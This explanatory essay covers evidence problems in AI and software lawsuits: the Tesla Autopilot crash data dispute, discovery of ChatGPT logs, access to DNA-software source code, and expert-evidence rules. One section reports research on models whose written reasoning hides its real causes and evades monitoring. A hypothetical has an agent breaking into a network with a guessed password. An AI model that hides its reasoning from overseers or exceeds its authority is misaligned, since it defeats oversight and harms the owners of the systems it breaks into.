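On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator and reached about 62 mph, overriding the 45 mph limit that Autopilot applied on that road. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family settled with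 McGee and then sued Tesla.

After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Engineers can turn the snapshot into an annotated video of what the car detected and planned to do. When the plaintiffs asked for this material in 2023, Tesla produced some camera footage and diagnostic logs but said it had no snapshot. It had searched its index for the car's identifiers, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

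In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* describes how a hacker known as greentheonly examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents for the plaintiffs. Within minutes he found the crash data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

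In the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused the plaintiffs' requests to enter judgment against Tesla or, alternatively, to treat Autopilot as proven defective. She held that Tesla had been negligent, but she wasn't persuaded that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. The plaintiffs had the data well before trial, and Tesla had to pay what they had spent on recovering and analysing it.

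The parties contested this issue before Judge Bloom ruled, but the ruling mainly records what the plaintiffs failed to prove. They had some evidence of intent, though a company can also lose track of a file by accident. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Tesla also withdrew a technician's statement that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer during the police investigation.

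### What the car detected

By June 2025 the parties agreed that Autopilot had still been on to some degree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). They also agreed that the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but had given no audible warning of them and had never applied its emergency brakes. They disagreed about whether McGee had disabled emergency braking by pressing the accelerator.

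The distances matter because the car was covering about 91 feet per second.

| What the car detected | Distance | Time left at 62 mph |
|---|---|---|
| The Tahoe, by radar (the plaintiffs' claim) | Over 350 feet | At least 3.8 seconds |
| The stop sign | About 200 feet | 2.2 seconds |
| A vehicle, in the annotated video | About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| A pedestrian, in the annotated video | About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

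On dry asphalt, a car braking hard from 62 mph needs roughly 160 feet to stop. Automatic braking at 170 feet might just have prevented the crash, and would at least have made it much less violent. A warning chime at that distance would have been nearly useless, since drivers typically need more than a second to react, but a driver warned at 350 feet who reacted within a second and a half could have stopped. The argument that Tesla should have warned McGee is therefore much stronger if the plaintiffs are right about the radar.

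Both sides wanted the jury to see the video. Tesla's lawyer said it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him. Both could be right. The snapshot established what the car detected, but the jury had to decide what a car should do with that information. An engineer would also want to know how often the software detects obstacles that aren't there, because braking hard for each one would also be dangerous.

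### Driver monitoring and intended roads

The plaintiffs' experts were Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems. Both criticised how Autopilot checked that drivers were paying attention. It measured the turning force on the steering wheel and issued warnings if it detected no hands. After three warnings it shut off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the night of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from a second.

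Moore argued that a one-week lockout after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, because either Autopilot would have been off that night or McGee would have paid more attention to avoid losing it. Tesla replied that McGee's strikeouts would have come at different times under a different rule, and that Moore's "empirical study" of lockouts consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Judge Bloom saw merit in both objections but let the jury hear the opinion, because expert evidence must be reliable but need not be certain. She also noted that Tesla had since introduced such a lockout.

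The strikeouts are good evidence that McGee was often inattentive with Autopilot on, but weaker evidence that Autopilot made him inattentive. The system issues these warnings only while it is in use, and there was no matching record of his manual driving. Both experts conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone without Autopilot. Tesla could have provided better evidence by comparing how drivers behaved before and after it introduced the one-week lockout.

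According to Tesla, the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. Tesla concluded that faster warnings about taking his hands off the wheel would have made no difference. But McGee spent part of that time looking for his phone on the floor, so the data also supports the plaintiffs' complaint that the sensor measured force on the wheel instead of attention.

The experts' other main criticism was that Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't designed for. The owner's manual reserved its steering feature for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could switch it on along a two-lane road with cross traffic. Tesla's own expert admitted that the company could have blocked this. Cummings pointed out that General Motors and Ford restricted their systems to suitable roads. Tesla answered that only General Motors could do so in 2019, and that General Motors' system needed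 stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla seems to be right about the date, since Ford's BlueCruise went on sale in 2021, but one competitor is enough to show that the restriction was feasible.

### The verdict and the appeal

Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026), so a jury heard the evidence. In August 2025, after less than a day of deliberation, the jurors put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. They ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

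The 33% is a share of the blame, not a measure of how much of the driving the software was doing. The verdict also doesn't show which criticism the jurors accepted. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) lists four theories that went to the jury: the intended roads, the driver monitoring, the missing warning or braking, and inadequate instructions to drivers. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that the emergency braking was defective.

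The missing file may also have influenced the jurors. Tesla complains that the judge ruled the data dispute irrelevant to punitive damages but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". The plaintiffs in effect invited an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party that lost, destroyed or withheld evidence. Such an inference makes most sense when the evidence is gone. Here the jurors had the snapshot and could judge how damaging it was, so Tesla's handling of it added little to the proof of a defect.

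Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). At that stage a judge decides whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict and whether the trial was fair, so her ruling was not her own finding about Autopilot. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August.

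Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, *Molander v. Tesla*, in California in 2023. Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway near Los Angeles and hit a tree, killing him and badly injuring his two passengers. The plaintiffs blamed Autopilot. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it wasn't clear Autopilot had been on. The jury cleared the company by nine votes to three, although Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says it "had no trouble" doing so. The jury found no manufacturing defect, but that finding did not settle whether Autopilot was on.

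In Benavides, the car's data largely settled that question. But the data may not explain the different results, because the cases also differed in other ways. The Florida victims were bystanders, and McGee was sober enough to give a clear account of his mistake.

### Twenty million conversations

After a crash, the parties have one obvious file to request, but in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, the evidence was spread across billions of ChatGPT conversations, most of them irrelevant and many private.

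On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase. The publishers suing OpenAI feared losing evidence, and suggested that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises. When a user called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program", Judge Wang answered that it only required a private company to retain data for a lawsuit. Judge Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September, but it had to keep what it had already saved.

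The publishers' suggestion about deleted chats was plausible but untested. Someone could test it by comparing how often articles appear in deleted and undeleted chats in the logs saved between May and September. The 20 million conversations that the experts later searched wouldn't work for this comparison, because they date from December 2022 to November 2024 and users had already erased many chats from that period.

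The publishers had first wanted 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed 20 million. The smaller sample gave a less precise estimate. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in it, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 36 for a sample of that size. With six times as many conversations and the same rate, the interval would have been about 20 to 28 per 20 million. The rate is tiny either way, so the extra 100 million conversations probably would not have changed the case.

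OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, arguing that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the dispute. On 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and in December she refused to reconsider. She reasoned that conversations without news articles were also relevant because OpenAI was relying on fair use. She also found that the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access to the chats adequately protected users.

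Judge Stein agreed in January 2026. He said the case OpenAI had cited, about secretly recorded phone calls, was different because ChatGPT users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI, which kept them lawfully. He also held that a judge need not choose the least intrusive form of discovery.

The ruling made sense on evidentiary grounds. If OpenAI had picked the relevant chats, the publishers could not have checked whether its search had missed anything, such as a close paraphrase. The privacy objection was still serious, because software that removes names and addresses can miss a story that identifies the user.

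### Duties to keep records

Judge Wang could only order OpenAI to keep logs that it was already creating, but the EU's AI Act requires some systems to create them. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 19 requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months, and organisations that use the system have a similar duty under Article 26. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

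These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

The Act would help a jobseeker or loan applicant more than the manufacturer in the hypothetical network case. A general coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it could break into a network, and cars are mostly subject to separate vehicle rules. Even where the logging duty applies, six months is a short time to keep logs. The Benavides plaintiffs sued two years after the crash and asked for the snapshot four years after it. Article 12 also doesn't list what each log entry must contain, except for some biometric systems, so a provider might record that its system rejected an applicant without recording the score.

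In the United States, a company must generally preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. *Woods v. Scissons* sets out the federal test for lost electronic evidence. The test applies when evidence is lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and other discovery cannot replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can impose the most severe measures, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable or ending the case, only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

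Judges don't grant such instructions automatically. In *Mannion v. Ameri-Can Freight Systems Incorporated et al*, the judge refused to let jurors decide whether a freight company had destroyed evidence and, if so, hold that against it. By contrast, in a trade-secrets dispute between two self-driving startups, WeRide and AllRide, AllRide had left automatic email deletion running and moved its staff to an app with disappearing messages. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) explains that the judge imposed terminating sanctions, which end the case against the offender. Because the sanctions were for destroying evidence, the outcome reveals little about whether AllRide's software contained stolen code.

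Tesla fared worse in a Florida state case about test records than it did in Benavides. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla produced 123,000 pages four days before a sanctions hearing, and that in October 2025 the judge found it had wilfully disregarded two orders. That finding doesn't establish what happened to the Benavides snapshot, but it makes an innocent explanation somewhat harder to believe the next time a Tesla file is missing.

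The intent requirement protects companies that lose data by accident, which is fair. But it gives developers little reason to record anything in the first place, because a company that never made a log can't be found to have destroyed it.

### What written reasoning proves about motive

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Suppose the agent in the network case wrote that an administrator had probably reused a password and that it would try the password on the file server, and then did so one second later. This text is strong evidence that the login was planned and not a random error, because the agent wrote it beforehand and then did what it described.

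Written reasoning is weaker evidence of why the agent targeted the file server. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested how well written reasoning reveals causes by giving models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The rates may not apply to newer models, but the experiment shows that written reasoning can leave out the real reason for an answer.

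More recent findings suggest that the problem is growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) finds that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text.

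A tribunal should therefore give more weight to a written plan that matches what the agent did than to a missing plan. If the agent's reasoning never mentioned breaking in, the developer couldn't fairly conclude that the break-in was an accident. The institute also found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning, so tribunals shouldn't ignore it. Lawyers should check that they have the original reasoning, since some developers show customers only a summary.

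The parties could test a supposed motive by experiment if the developer kept the model. Suppose the agent's instructions were to finish the job "by any means". Experts could restart the agent from the same point 100 times with that phrase and 100 times without it. If the agent broke in 60 times with the phrase and 5 times without it, the phrase made a large difference, whether or not the agent ever mentioned it.

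In many lawsuits the developer's state of mind matters more than the model's. If the developer's logs from earlier months contained many plans by the model to use other people's passwords, they would be evidence that the developer had been warned, even if the model's written reasoning was an unreliable guide to its motives. Tesla's record of McGee's strikeouts helped the plaintiffs for the same reason, and similar records may matter in California's suit against OpenAI.

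### What an agent's log should contain

To reconstruct the break-in, the experts would need the following records.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether later tests used the same system |
| All instructions, including text the agent read in files or on websites | Whether the user, the developer or an outsider prompted the break-in |
| Every tool call and its result | What the agent did, and what it knew when it took the next step |
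| Permissions, and who granted them | Whether the agent went beyond its authority |
| Human approvals and interruptions | How far it acted without a person |
| Timestamps from a reliable clock | Whether its actions match the victim's records |
| Original written reasoning | Whether it had described a plan before acting |
| Proof against tampering | Whether anyone changed the log afterwards |

Developers can make tampering detectable with a hash, a short code that is calculated from data and changes if the data changes. Each log entry gets a hash calculated from its own content and the previous entry's hash: *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *entry*ₙ). If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. The developer could hide the alteration by recalculating them all, so it should also send the latest hash to an outside organisation every hour or so. The hashes in an altered log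 would then not match the organisation's copies.

This method can't show that the log was complete or accurate to begin with. A developer could leave out an embarrassing tool call before calculating the hash. To catch that, the experts would compare the log with records the developer doesn't control, such as the victim's network logs. The Benavides plaintiffs were lucky to have such a record in the car's own computer, which the police had kept.

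## Access to source code, training data and models

A complete log would show what the agent in the network case did that night, but not whether it could do it again or what it would have done with different instructions. Sometimes the dispute is about whether the software's answer is right. If a program reports that a defendant's DNA is on a gun, the defendant already has a record of that answer, but may need the program itself to check it.

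American courts have repeatedly considered access to source code in cases about TrueAllele, a statistical program that analyses DNA samples too faint or too mixed for ordinary methods. Mark Perlin co-founded Cybergenetics, which sells it. TrueAllele reports a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample with the probability if an unrelated person did instead. The program is much simpler than a modern AI model, but the arguments for keeping it secret are similar.

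### One program, two rulings

California prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a murder from 1977. A laboratory matched his DNA to sperm from the victim's body and estimated that about one African American in 10,000 would have the same profile. Cybergenetics, using its TrueAllele program, later calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer cited the difference between the two figures and asked for TrueAllele's source code, the program's human-readable instructions.

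In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the trial judge ordered the prosecution to disclose TrueAllele's source code to the defendant, Chubbs, under a protective order, which limits who may see a secret and how they may use it. The prosecution refused, so the judge excluded the TrueAllele results. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It required Chubbs to show specifically why he needed the code, and found that his expert had called it essential without explaining how he would use it. The court added that the defence already had manuals, patents and articles, and that its lawyer evidently understood the method.

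The court was right that the defence had been vague, but understanding what a program is supposed to calculate doesn't show whether it does so correctly. The gap between the two figures isn't proof of an error, since TrueAllele uses more of the data, but nobody could confirm a ratio of 1.62 quintillion directly. If the ratios are sound, at most one unrelated person in 1.62 quintillion should score that high. A study with a million comparisons can directly check ratios only up to about a million. Larger ratios depend on the program's assumptions and on the code that applies them.

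In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reached the opposite result. Police had found a revolver along the path Pickett took after a fatal shooting, and TrueAllele identified his DNA on it. The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies conducted by Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the other. The judges said none of the studies had checked whether the code correctly carried out the method.

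A developer's own studies can still be accurate, and other scientists can try to repeat published work. But the developer may not have tested samples like the defendant's. Upturn, an advocacy group, also pointed out that the software version used on Pickett's sample was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

Eighteen courts, including the one in Chubbs's case, had already refused access to the code. The New Jersey judges called these rulings a "house of cards" because they relied on Perlin's evidence and on one another. The first ruling, in Pennsylvania in 2012, had cited two studies, both of which Perlin co-wrote.

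New Jersey also requires a defendant to show a particular need. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including expert evidence, how specific the request is, how the court can protect the secret, and anything unusual about the case. Pickett's expert had explained in detail how he would run and test the code. The prosecution had offered an inspection at its own office, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. Perlin had argued that the code was unnecessary, estimating that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. The judges took his estimate as evidence that merely looking at the code would be inadequate.

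They ordered access under a protective order. They did not find that TrueAllele was unreliable.

The judges' best example of why access matters was FST, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of cases. Outsiders who read its code found that it silently dropped some data from the calculation, which tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Validation studies had missed this. The judges' other example, a rival program called STRmix, is weaker. Their introduction says that disclosure of the code revealed its errors, but they later acknowledge that testing had found them first. STRmix (2021) complained that briefs in the case had misdescribed its program.

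Cybergenetics (2022) calls requests for its code a "gambit" and argues that scientists establish reliability by testing the finished program. A defence expert with a working copy could learn a lot by running hundreds of mixtures from known contributors and counting the false matches, though the company has an obvious interest in making this argument. Chubbs got neither the code nor a working copy, which cost $60,000. Cybergenetics offered only to demonstrate the software and run a limited set of tests for him. Ideally an expert would have a working copy to find errors and the source code to find their causes.

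Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties contested access to the source code, and courts refused access in 21. In the three exceptions, all fairly recent, the defence could point to errors that independent review had found in comparable software. Cen and colleagues conclude that the legal test for scientific evidence made little difference, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Courts granted access in one of 13 cases under the *Frye* test, which asks whether scientists generally accept a method, and in one of four under *Daubert*, which looks more directly at reliability. If later courts copied earlier ones, the 21 refusals are also not independent judgments. In 2018, a California appeal court similarly refused a defendant access to STRmix's source code (Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*).

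### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores along with other reasons when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores properly because the developer kept its formula secret.

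In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether this violated Loomis's right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. It ruled against him 7–0 but limited how judges may use the scores, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). According to Cen and colleagues, the court reasoned that Loomis could check the program's inputs and dispute its scores. The court also relied on a New York study of the program's accuracy, while acknowledging that nobody had completed one for Wisconsin. It required any report to a sentencing judge that includes a COMPAS score to carry a written warning about these limits.

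A judge who reads the warning learns that the score may be wrong, but not how often. The developer's secret formula alone wouldn't have shown the error rate either. It might have shown, for example, that Loomis's age counted for more than his criminal record, but measuring accuracy would require following a few thousand Wisconsin defendants and comparing their scores with what they later did. The state's records could have helped Loomis more than the formula.

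In 2017 a federal judge in Texas suggested a different remedy in a case about secret software that Houston's school district had used to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The teachers' expert saw some of the code but still couldn't reproduce the scores, because each one depended on data about other teachers and their students. The judge wrote that the proper remedy for such a policy was to overturn it, "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify. Overturning the policy works when a public body can manage without the software, but it doesn't help someone who has to prove what the software does.

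### Searching OpenAI's training data

The *New York Times* wanted to establish which of its articles OpenAI had used for training. OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers search its training data in a tightly controlled environment, which the court called "the sandbox", rather than hand over the datasets. It gave them two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for the search.

The newspapers' lawyers spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data. In November 2024, their programs and search results on one machine were lost. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the sandbox used for the search. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, and the newspapers said that without these they could no longer use it to trace where their articles appeared. They then asked OpenAI to admit or deny specific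 facts about the data. OpenAI objected that this amounted to nearly 500 million requests.

The two sides eventually agreed that the newspapers would supply web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles, and OpenAI would search for both. An address search misses copies on other websites, and a word search misses paraphrases. A six-word match can also be a stock phrase. An 800-word article contains 795 overlapping six-word sequences. If three appear in a training document, that means little, but if 700 do, the document almost certainly contains the article. The experts should therefore report how many sequences match in each document, not just whether any do.

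Even a perfect search would establish only that OpenAI had the articles. To establish whether a model can reproduce them, the newspapers need the model or its outputs.

Whoever runs the search also has to know where to look. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over the training of Meta's Llama models, a company witness testified that Meta could find no evidence of what it had downloaded from a pirate library. Meta later produced an employee's download logs. The authors learned of another relevant database only because a document they had received linked to it.

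### A demand that defeats itself

In such disputes, a party often needs access to justify its request for access, a Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe. The opponent can also object that the evidence is secret or too costly to produce. Cen and colleagues call the result the "privatization of proof". Pickett avoided the Catch-22 partly by luck, because another court had already forced disclosure of a similar program.

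The jobseekers suing Workday asked for the data it had used to check a screening tool for bias. Workday replied that no such data existed because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The jobseekers pointed to a company fact sheet that mentioned statistical testing for bias, but according to Cen and colleagues, the judge accepted Workday's answer. When the jobseekers asked for records of applicants, Workday said the records belonged to the employers, and the employers referred the jobseekers back to Workday.

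The paper lists seven things that one side usually has and the other lacks: the model, its data, its documentation, logs of its use, expertise, computing power, and the infrastructure for running tests. According to the paper, one kind of access can often replace another. For example, the judge in the UnitedHealth case refused the families nH Predict's source code but allowed them documents about how the tool worked and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. Those documents may well be more useful than the code for a claim that the insurer broke a promise about doctors.

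The proposed test has three steps. The court first compares what each side has. It rejects the request if the requesting party could already prove its claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything its opponent has.

Next, the court works out a baseline, the least access that would let the party reproduce the elements of its claim. In a hiring case, this might be permission to run sample applications through the software. With *B* for the benefit of access and *R* for its risk, the request passes if

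*B*(requested) / *R*(requested) ≥ *B*(baseline) / *R*(baseline).

The benefit is what the requesting party would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. The risk is the producing party's possible loss, weighted by how likely it is.

In the third step, the producing party can offer a substitute, such as a neutral expert or a secure testing environment. It must serve the requesting party's purpose equally well and must not lower the benefit-to-risk ratio. A producing party that cares enough about secrecy may instead accept an adverse inference.

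This removes the circularity. A party that asks only for the baseline always passes the second step, because the two ratios are then equal.

### Can a court calculate the ratio?

The definition of benefit can favor requests for more access than a claimant needs. Suppose a claimant needs only to send questions to a model. Arranging this independently would cost $1 million, and the access exposes the developer to an expected loss of $100,000, so the baseline ratio of benefit to risk is 10. The claimant asks instead for the model's weights (its parameters). Training an equivalent model would cost $500 million. If there is a 1% chance of a leak that would cost the developer $1 billion, the risk is $10 million and the ratio is 50. The request passes, although sending questions would have been enough. The developer might also be unable to substitute question access in the third step, because the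 ratio for that access is only 10.

Cen and colleagues expect requests for weights to fail in most cases because the weights would add little. That is sensible, but it treats benefit as usefulness in proving the claim, whereas they define it as replacement cost. They chose that definition because nobody can know in advance how much a piece of evidence will help. But judges already have to guess this roughly when they decide whether discovery is proportionate, and a rough guess about usefulness seems better than a precise figure for replacement cost.

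Risk is hard to measure too. Nobody has good figures on how often experts leak weights, and the developer will supply the estimate of its own loss. But the inequality can be rearranged:

*B*(requested) / *B*(baseline) ≥ *R*(requested) / *R*(baseline).

The court then only has to judge how many times more useful and how many times riskier the requested access is than the alternative. If both kinds of access expose the same secret, its value cancels out, and the relative risk depends only on how likely each is to cause a leak. Judges could often make that comparison without assigning a monetary value to anything.

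A developer might still object that the test undervalues trade secrets. If a claimant can't prove the claim without the weights, the weights are the baseline, and the request passes the second step however valuable they are. This could happen over a claim worth $10,000, because neither benefit nor risk depends on what is at stake in the lawsuit. The federal rule on discovery lists the importance of the issues and the amount in dispute. Adding those factors to the test would protect developers in small cases and help defendants such as Pickett, who faced a murder charge.

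A general exception for business secrets was deliberately left out, because courts have let such an exception override the need for evidence. Protective orders make the omission easier to defend. The New Jersey Appellate Division noted that a model order for patent cases in northern California lets experts print parts of an opponent's code, with no automatic fine. However, a court can punish a leak but can't reverse it, and someone who copies a model's weights has most of the product.

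### An invented dispute over weights

Suppose a state sues a developer, alleging that the developer's model can break into hospital networks without human help. The public version refuses requests to do this, so the state can't use that version to measure the capability. The state demands the model's weights. The developer instead offers to let the state's experts test the model under supervision at the developer's offices.

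The state passes the first step, since it can't prove its claim from outside and probably could with the developer's access. The baseline would be supervised testing with the safeguards off, in which the experts have hacking tools, a realistic practice network and enough computing time. Suppose the judge thinks this would give the experts an 80% chance of reaching a reliable answer, and that having the weights would raise the chance to 90%, because they could also retrain the model and study its internal workings without the developer's help. The weights are then 1.125 times as useful as the baseline. If the chance of theft is 1 in 10,000 during supervised testing and 1 in 100 for a copy in a state laboratory, they are also 100 times as risky. The request for the weights fails, and would still fail if the judge had overestimated the difference in risk by a factor of ten.

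Cen and colleagues consider only the risk to the producing party, but someone who stole a copy of this model could use it against hospitals. A court should also weigh that risk to the public when deciding whether to allow another copy. Stronger state evidence that the model is dangerous also strengthens the case against copying it.

Whether the developer's offer is good enough depends on its terms. Even with the safeguards off, 50 failures in 50 independent attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%. The state's experts should choose the tasks and prompts, and should be able to retrain the model on the developer's computers. A neutral supervisor could watch for theft without showing the developer's lawyers every prompt, and could compare hashes to confirm that the experts were testing the released weights. If the tests did not settle the question, the judge could reconsider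 the request for a copy.

Under the third step, the developer could also propose an adverse inference that the model has the capability. That might decide the lawsuit, but the state would not learn how often the model succeeds or which networks are vulnerable. It would need to know both to choose a sensible remedy.

### Retired versions

The relevant version of an AI system may no longer be running by the time a judge grants access. Cen and colleagues give the example of a publisher who wants to compare models released before and after an article appeared. If the models are similar in size and only the later ones can reproduce the article, they probably learned the text from it rather than predicting common journalistic phrases. The publisher can't make this comparison without the older models. Cen and colleagues would let the developer offer a search of the training data instead, if that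 served the publisher's purpose equally well. A search would show whether the data included the article, but not whether a retired model could reproduce it.

Storing an old model costs less than running it. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it requires expensive specialised hardware, but only for as long as the tests last. A court could therefore order a developer to store the disputed version at the start of a case, even if the developer objects that keeping old models is too expensive, and decide later who should pay to run it.

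Recreating the product takes more than the weights, so the developer should also save the standing instructions it gave the model, the settings, the filters and the software that connected the model to its tools. Some parts may be impossible to restore. In the *New York Times* case, earlier data from Bing's search index was no longer available because Microsoft constantly updates the index. If a chatbot's answer depended on a web search, experts could run the same model again and get a different answer.

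## Expert witnesses and the reliability of AI evaluations

An expert who has tested a model must persuade the judge that her methods are sound enough for a jury to hear about them. American judges developed this screening, called gatekeeping, in earlier cases about lie detectors and the side effects of medicines.

### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to admit the results of an early lie detector because scientists in the relevant fields had not generally accepted it. New York and several other states still use this general acceptance standard for scientific evidence. It spares judges from assessing the science, but it can keep out a good new method and let in a poor one that the field has accepted.

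The Supreme Court replaced the test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. Federal judges now have to assess reliability themselves. The Court suggested that they consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. A method doesn't have to do well on every factor. In *United States v. Sterlingov* (2024), the judge admitted a program's tracing of cryptocurrency payments although nobody had compiled an error rate for the program, according to the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz.

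Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts, that the methods are reliable, and that the expert applied them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party must show it is more likely than not that the testimony meets these requirements. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been treating them as questions of weight for the jury. The standard applies to the expert's methods, so a judge may admit an opinion she thinks is probably wrong.

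English civil courts do much less screening, partly because judges there usually sit without a jury. An expert needs the court's permission to give evidence and owes a duty to the court that overrides any duty to the client. According to Hogan Lovells, UK courts tend to look beyond headline benchmark scores and ask whether the supplier tested its product with real users and data in real operating conditions. A weak evaluation is therefore more likely to be admitted in London than in New York, but the judge may give it almost no weight.

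### Evidence from a machine with no expert

A party may also want to offer an AI system's conclusion without calling an expert. In *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?* (2026), Harris, a New Hampshire trial lawyer, describes uploading three security videos of a fatal road accident to Claude, which estimated the car's speed and stopping distances. He asks whether he could put Claude's opinion before a jury.

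In August 2025 the federal committee published a proposed Rule 707 for this situation. It applied when "machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert witness", and required such evidence to meet the standards of Rule 702 if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to. Simple scientific instruments were exempt. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) records more than 70 written comments on the proposal. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant (Lexvisio (2026)). Other critics feared it would encourage parties to do without experts, but the law professor Andrea Roth replied that the existing rules already let them (Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

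The committee's revised draft of May 2026 covers "a product of artificial intelligence" and would normally require an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice. An explanatory note suggests that judges consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it, and whether the opponent has access to it.

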